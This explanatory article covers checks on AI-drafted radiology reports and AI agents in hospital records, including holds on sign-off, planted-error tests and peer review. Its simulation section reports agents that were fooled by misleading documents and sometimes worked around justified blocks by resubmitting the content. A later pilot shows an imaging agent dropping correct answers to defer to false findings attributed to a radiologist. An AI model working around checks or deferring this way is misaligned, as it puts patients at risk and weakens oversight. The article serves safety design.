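A first read isn't independent if the radiologist has already seen the AI's result in the worklist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a national breast screening programme in which the worklist showed which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. They did this because marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

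Timing can also disrupt a plan to show radiologists the AI's results either before they read a scan or only after they finish, because an alert may appear partway through the reading. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) analyzed how 148 radiologists used software that detects lung clots. A median of 99.7% of the software's alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan.

### What the software holds back

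The RIS or reporting software can also lock the sign-off button until the radiologist has completed a particular step. The table gives some possible holds, which a hospital would need to test:

| Required check | Sign-off stays locked until | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Size close to a threshold | The radiologist measures it again on the image | They adjust the measurement to match the draft |
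| Independent read | The radiologist saves a conclusion, which opens the draft | They save "normal" for every scan |
| Search for metastases | The radiologist records a result for each organ on a list | They mark the whole list normal at once |
| Independent second reader | A second radiologist saves a conclusion without seeing the first | They ask the first reader what to write |

A hold works better if it requires an answer that can turn out to be wrong, such as the diameter of the largest node. Anyone can answer "Have you reviewed the images?" without looking at them.

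Holds must not delay emergency care, so a radiologist should be able to release a critical finding while the rest of the report stays locked. The software should log each emergency release so the hospital can tell whether radiologists routinely bypass the hold, which would make it ineffective.

The software can also make checking easier. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* proposes labelling each drafted sentence with its source, such as a measurement, an earlier report or an AI model, and flagging unsupported claims before sign-off.

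*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) tested a related idea with one radiologist and 100 AI-drafted X-ray reports. The radiologist first checked the reports against the X-rays and found significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist checked them again with a record of how the AI had examined each region, and found the same eight and three more. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, or roughly ten extra minutes for each additional faulty report found. Some of the gain may have come from looking a second time.

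### Holding back AI agents: the Charité simulation

AI agents that write into hospital records need holds too, because their entries may never pass through a radiologist's sign-off. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested such holds at the Charité hospital in Berlin, using simulated records of invented patients. The agents had three kinds of task:

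- recording what a scan found and who had been told
- writing the radiology section of a tumour board draft
- updating the status of a recommended follow-up

The study had 48 base scenarios, 16 for each task. For 43 of them, the researchers made a second version in which an outside document contained a misleading statement. Six agents, each using a different language model, attempted all 91 versions under each of three levels of protection, which gave 1,638 episodes.

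The first level had only permissions and basic system checks, such as whether the patient existed. The second added 11 fixed rules that checked, for example, whether a cited report was current and belonged to the right examination. The third added a language model that checked each proposed entry against the documents available to the agent. When a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

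The main outcome was the share of episodes with a high-severity error, one that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as recording a finding on the wrong side.

| Protection | Episodes with a high-severity error | Change from permissions only, in percentage points (95% interval) | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – | – |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% | −2.8 (−6.1 to +0.5) | 125 of 196 (64%) |
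| Rules and AI checker added | 13.2% | −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0) | 404 of 595 (68%) |

The interval for fixed rules alone includes zero, so that drop could be due to chance. Together, the two layers prevented about a third of the high-severity errors. The choice of agent mattered more. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

The rules worked well when an agent mixed up its sources. In one episode, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in the lung, and nobody had documented telling the clinician. An X-ray report from the day before recorded a phone call about a different finding, fluid around the lung. The agent tried to add this call to the CT summary, which could have led readers to think that somebody had already passed on the CT result. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed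 the statement and asked for someone to tell the clinician about the clot in person.

The rules couldn't catch outside information that was plausible but false. In another scenario, a transfer letter gave the wrong side for a pneumothorax. A rule can check that the letter exists and is about the right patient, but not which lung has collapsed. Even with both layers, 17.4% of the episodes with misleading information ended in a high-severity error.

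The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of the false statements they wrote in those episodes cited it. The problem was mostly that they believed what they read, so requiring them to open every document would do little good.

The unnecessary blocks didn't measurably reduce the agents' success at their tasks, because the agents could revise and try again. But sending each one to a radiologist would be a serious burden. With both layers, there were about 12 unnecessary blocks for every high-severity error avoided, although some of the other blocks prevented less serious errors. Staff who got that many false alarms might soon approve blocked entries without reading them. In 24% of the episodes with at least one justified block, a high-severity error still remained, for example because the agent deleted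 the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content.

The simulation used German text and no images, so its error rates don't show how often agents would make errors in a real hospital. The comparison between safeguards and the timing of the errors are more useful. Of the high-severity violations, 45% occurred when the agent wrote its summary, draft or status update, and 55% when it reported the task as complete. None occurred while it was looking up information.

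Eminovic and colleagues therefore recommend human confirmation before a task is closed. They also suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and requiring agents to state their uncertainty when sources disagree. Human reviewers should concentrate on statements the safeguards can't verify. For the pneumothorax, a radiologist should look at the X-ray and confirm the side before the summary enters the record.

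### Can an AI checker replace the human one?

In the Charité simulation, the AI checker had the relevant documents in front of it. It has a harder job when a draft leaves something out. Fox and colleagues, who found that AI judges detect omissions in clinical notes little better than chance, also measured how often the judges raised false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, their results would work out roughly as follows:

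| Method | Notes with omissions found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge that scores the whole note | 8 | 59 | 12% |
| Checks each fact, in a single request to the model | 37 | 56 | 40% |
| Checks each fact, in several requests | 25 | 24 | 50% |

Checking each fact from the consultation transcript turns the open question "Is anything missing?" into a series of questions that the model can answer.

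Human reviewers aren't necessarily better than AI judges at catching errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The best AI method found a similar share of notes with omissions, though on a different task. Fox's company also runs AI judges of this kind.

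A radiology department could use the same approach for staging scans. Software could check that a draft mentions the liver, adrenal glands, bones and other lung, and return the draft if any is missing. But it couldn't verify a statement like "adrenal glands normal" without examining the scan.

AI checkers can also be wrong about errors that are visible in the text. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model looked for problems such as a critical finding with no record that anyone had communicated it. In an expert evaluation of 45 reports, the model's reasoning was fully correct in 29 (64%) and mostly correct in another six.

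Even a checker that examines the images may still defer to the person it is checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a small pilot in which AI agents first answered a question about an image correctly and then received a false finding. The strongest model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding was attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The findings also reached the model in different ways, so the attribution may not fully explain the difference. Still, a hospital should have the checker record its own findings before it receives the radiologist's conclusion.

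An AI checker can be a useful extra safeguard, but it shouldn't count as the independent read or second reader that a higher tier requires.

### Who has to confirm?

The radiology information system (RIS) can restrict who completes each check. For example, it could keep a trainee's report preliminary until a senior radiologist confirms it. For scans that need two readers, it could keep the report unsigned until both have finished.

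Disagreements between the two readers take extra time to resolve. Sossavi and colleagues cite the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists reading each mammogram and the number of cases needing arbitration rose by 38%. A hospital that requires a second reader should therefore set aside time for a third to arbitrate. Otherwise, tired colleagues may settle disagreements by giving way.

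A second signature can easily become a formality. A radiologist with 40 reports waiting at the end of the day may sign them all after reading only the text. The RIS can prevent batch signing for these reports, and the hospital can track how often the two readers disagree. In the Dutch study of bladder cancer, second readings led to an important change of stage for 5.5% of patients. If another hospital had a similar true rate, a run of 100 scans without such a change would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. Such a run would be a good reason to ask how the second readings are done.

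### What a low edit rate means

The American College of Radiology suggests that practices monitor how often radiologists override or modify AI results. This could identify software that performs badly or radiologists who need more training. The reporting software can do much of the counting if it saves both the original draft and the signed report.

A low rate is difficult to interpret. These two hypothetical radiologists each correct eight significant errors in 1,000 drafts:

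| Per 1,000 drafts | Good drafts, careful radiologist | Poor drafts, inattentive radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a significant error | 10 | 40 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 8 | 8 |
| Errors left in signed reports | 2 | 32 |

Doctors can also check a draft thoroughly and change very little. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed an average of 8.3% of the text. They reported no significant time savings, which the paper attributes to the fact that they still had to verify everything.

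To tell the two radiologists apart, the hospital needs an independent estimate of how often the drafts are wrong. It can get one by extending tier 1's random independent reads to the other tiers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software engineering, recommends comparing reviewers' override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work.

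The kind of edit also matters. A one-word correction from "left" to "right" may prevent an operation on the wrong kidney, so it can matter more to the patient than a paragraph rewritten for style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly criticizes studies that give each clinical note an overall similarity score without showing what changed. A hospital should separately count corrections to side, size, certainty and recommendations, as well as findings that radiologists added or removed. A radiologist who regularly removes false findings but never adds a missing one may be checking only the sentences in the draft.

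Viewing logs can help, but they are easy to misread. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists who hovered over the AI result finished reports on suspected clots in an average of 30 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for those who didn't. But the median saving was only 1.4 minutes, so a few very slow reports probably account for most of the difference between the averages. Neither figure shows who looked more carefully. A radiologist can also meet a minimum viewing time by leaving the scan open without looking at it. Logs are better for spotting clear failures, such as a signed staging report for a scan whose lung images nobody opened.

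### Testing radiologists with planted errors

A hospital can directly measure how often radiologists catch errors in AI drafts by planting some. It takes an old scan with a known diagnosis, puts an error in the draft report and adds the case to the ordinary worklist. After the radiologist signs off, the software must intercept the report before it reaches a clinician or a patient's record, and then show the radiologist the correct diagnosis.

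Airports similarly use software to insert stored images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags, to measure screeners' performance and give them regular feedback. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognize some of the images as artificial. Radiologists would likewise recognize planted errors as artificial if every one were as obvious as a prostate in a woman's report.

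Planted cases can also change how people read. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task to make targets seem more common. In the second experiment, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Participants had become more willing to report a target, but no better at telling targets from normal images. A hospital should therefore include correct drafts among its test cases and count how often radiologists introduce errors into them.

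Small tests are too imprecise to judge individual radiologists fairly. A radiologist who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. For a department that catches 80 of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. Results are more useful for comparing types of error or software versions than for ranking radiologists. At least half of the planted errors should probably be omissions, because ordinary edit logs contain only the omissions that somebody noticed.

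The hospital should also run some tests without the AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how better software can leave an organization less prepared for a breakdown. In its example, the organization with the better checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organization with the worst checker. But its staff stop practising, so when the checker first fails, they detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organization. These figures come from the model, not from measurements of radiologists.

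Other professions require recent practice. Gan and Gan note that to fly a type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in it in the past 90 days. A hospital could similarly have each radiologist read some lists every month without AI. This would use up some of the time the drafts save, but it would show whether the department could cope if the software failed overnight.

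### Peer review after sign-off

Many departments already review a sample of signed reports. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme, a radiologist scores how far they agree with a colleague's earlier interpretation. This usually happens when the radiologist looks back at a patient's old scan while reading a new one.

Reviewers can normally see the original report, which makes it easy to agree with. They may also be reluctant to criticise a colleague. To audit AI drafts, the hospital should hide the report until the reviewer has recorded their own findings, and never reveal whether it began as an AI draft. It should also choose scans at random within each tier, because a sample that depends on patients coming back will miss many who don't return.

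Peer-review scores can be hard to act on because averages can hide rare, dangerous misses, so an audit should list those misses individually. For example, in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists either edited AI drafts or wrote their own reports, and a senior radiologist finalised them. Scores based on RADPEER averaged 4.30 for the reports with AI and 4.14 for those without, a small improvement in agreement.

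### Registries and accreditation

A single hospital sees too few cases of most emergencies to judge its software quickly. The Assess-AI registry, which compares AI results with labels taken from radiology reports, lets hospitals measure their results against national benchmarks. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled by June 2026.

The registry covers 12 uses of AI, including detecting lung clots, pneumothorax, misplaced tubes and free air in the abdomen, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). It doesn't cover cancer staging or whole draft reports. A hospital could use the registry to notice that an update had made its pneumothorax software worse. Tessa Cook, who will chair the College's informatics commission, said in June that the team was working on better reference standards by connecting the registry to electronic health records.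 A later operation or biopsy result could then reveal a mistake that both the AI and the radiologist had made.

The College's ARCH-AI programme recognizes sites that follow its guidance on using AI. To qualify, a site needs a governance group, an inventory of its AI tools, tests on local data before use, continued monitoring and rules for when to stop using a tool. These requirements are sensible, but a hospital could meet all of them and still not know how many omissions its radiologists catch.

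In May 2026, the College's council backed developing a formal accreditation programme, with final approval expected in spring 2027, according to a paper Cook cited. The College could make accreditation much more useful by asking for results from blinded reviews or planted errors, as well as policies and committee minutes.

### When a radiologist rejects the AI

Radiologists notice many AI errors that never reach the vendor. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the radiologist Hugh Harvey said that users may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports, but that very few people publish them (Carey, 2026, in *ECR*). Some vendors make cases difficult to report, and a busy radiologist is unlikely to search a manual for an email address.

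A reject button in PACS would help, and Peter Mildenberger is piloting this kind of feedback. Sergey Morozov stressed that somebody must check the rejections, because radiologists can be wrong too. Each rejection should go to a named person in the department, who compares it with the images and later results and sends confirmed errors to the vendor. The record should include the software version and the original draft, because without the draft nobody can tell whether the AI or the radiologist introduced the mistake.

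Some people at the congress worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against the radiologist. Harvey answered that trends matter more than single cases. If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is probably at fault, but if only one radiologist does, that radiologist may be. However, the one who disagrees may also be the only one looking properly, so the department should check a sample of that radiologist's cases before drawing a conclusion.

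Reject buttons record only the errors somebody noticed, so hospitals also need to investigate harm discovered later. The American College of Radiology advises practices to use their regular peer review to examine complications and adverse events that may be related to AI. If a surgeon finds a metastasis that the report didn't mention, the investigation should establish whether the draft omitted it, whether the radiologist read the scan first and whether the case was in the right tier. The hospital should also check other recent reports for the same omission, since the software may have repeated it.

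Somebody needs the authority to act on these results. Morozov recommends a governance committee that can retire a tool or order new training. The committee should set its error limits before anyone is under pressure to defend the software. For example, it could agree to suspend AI drafts for staging scans if a blinded review finds more than two missed metastases in 300 signed reports. Radiologists would then return to ordinary dictation for those scans until the department found the cause.
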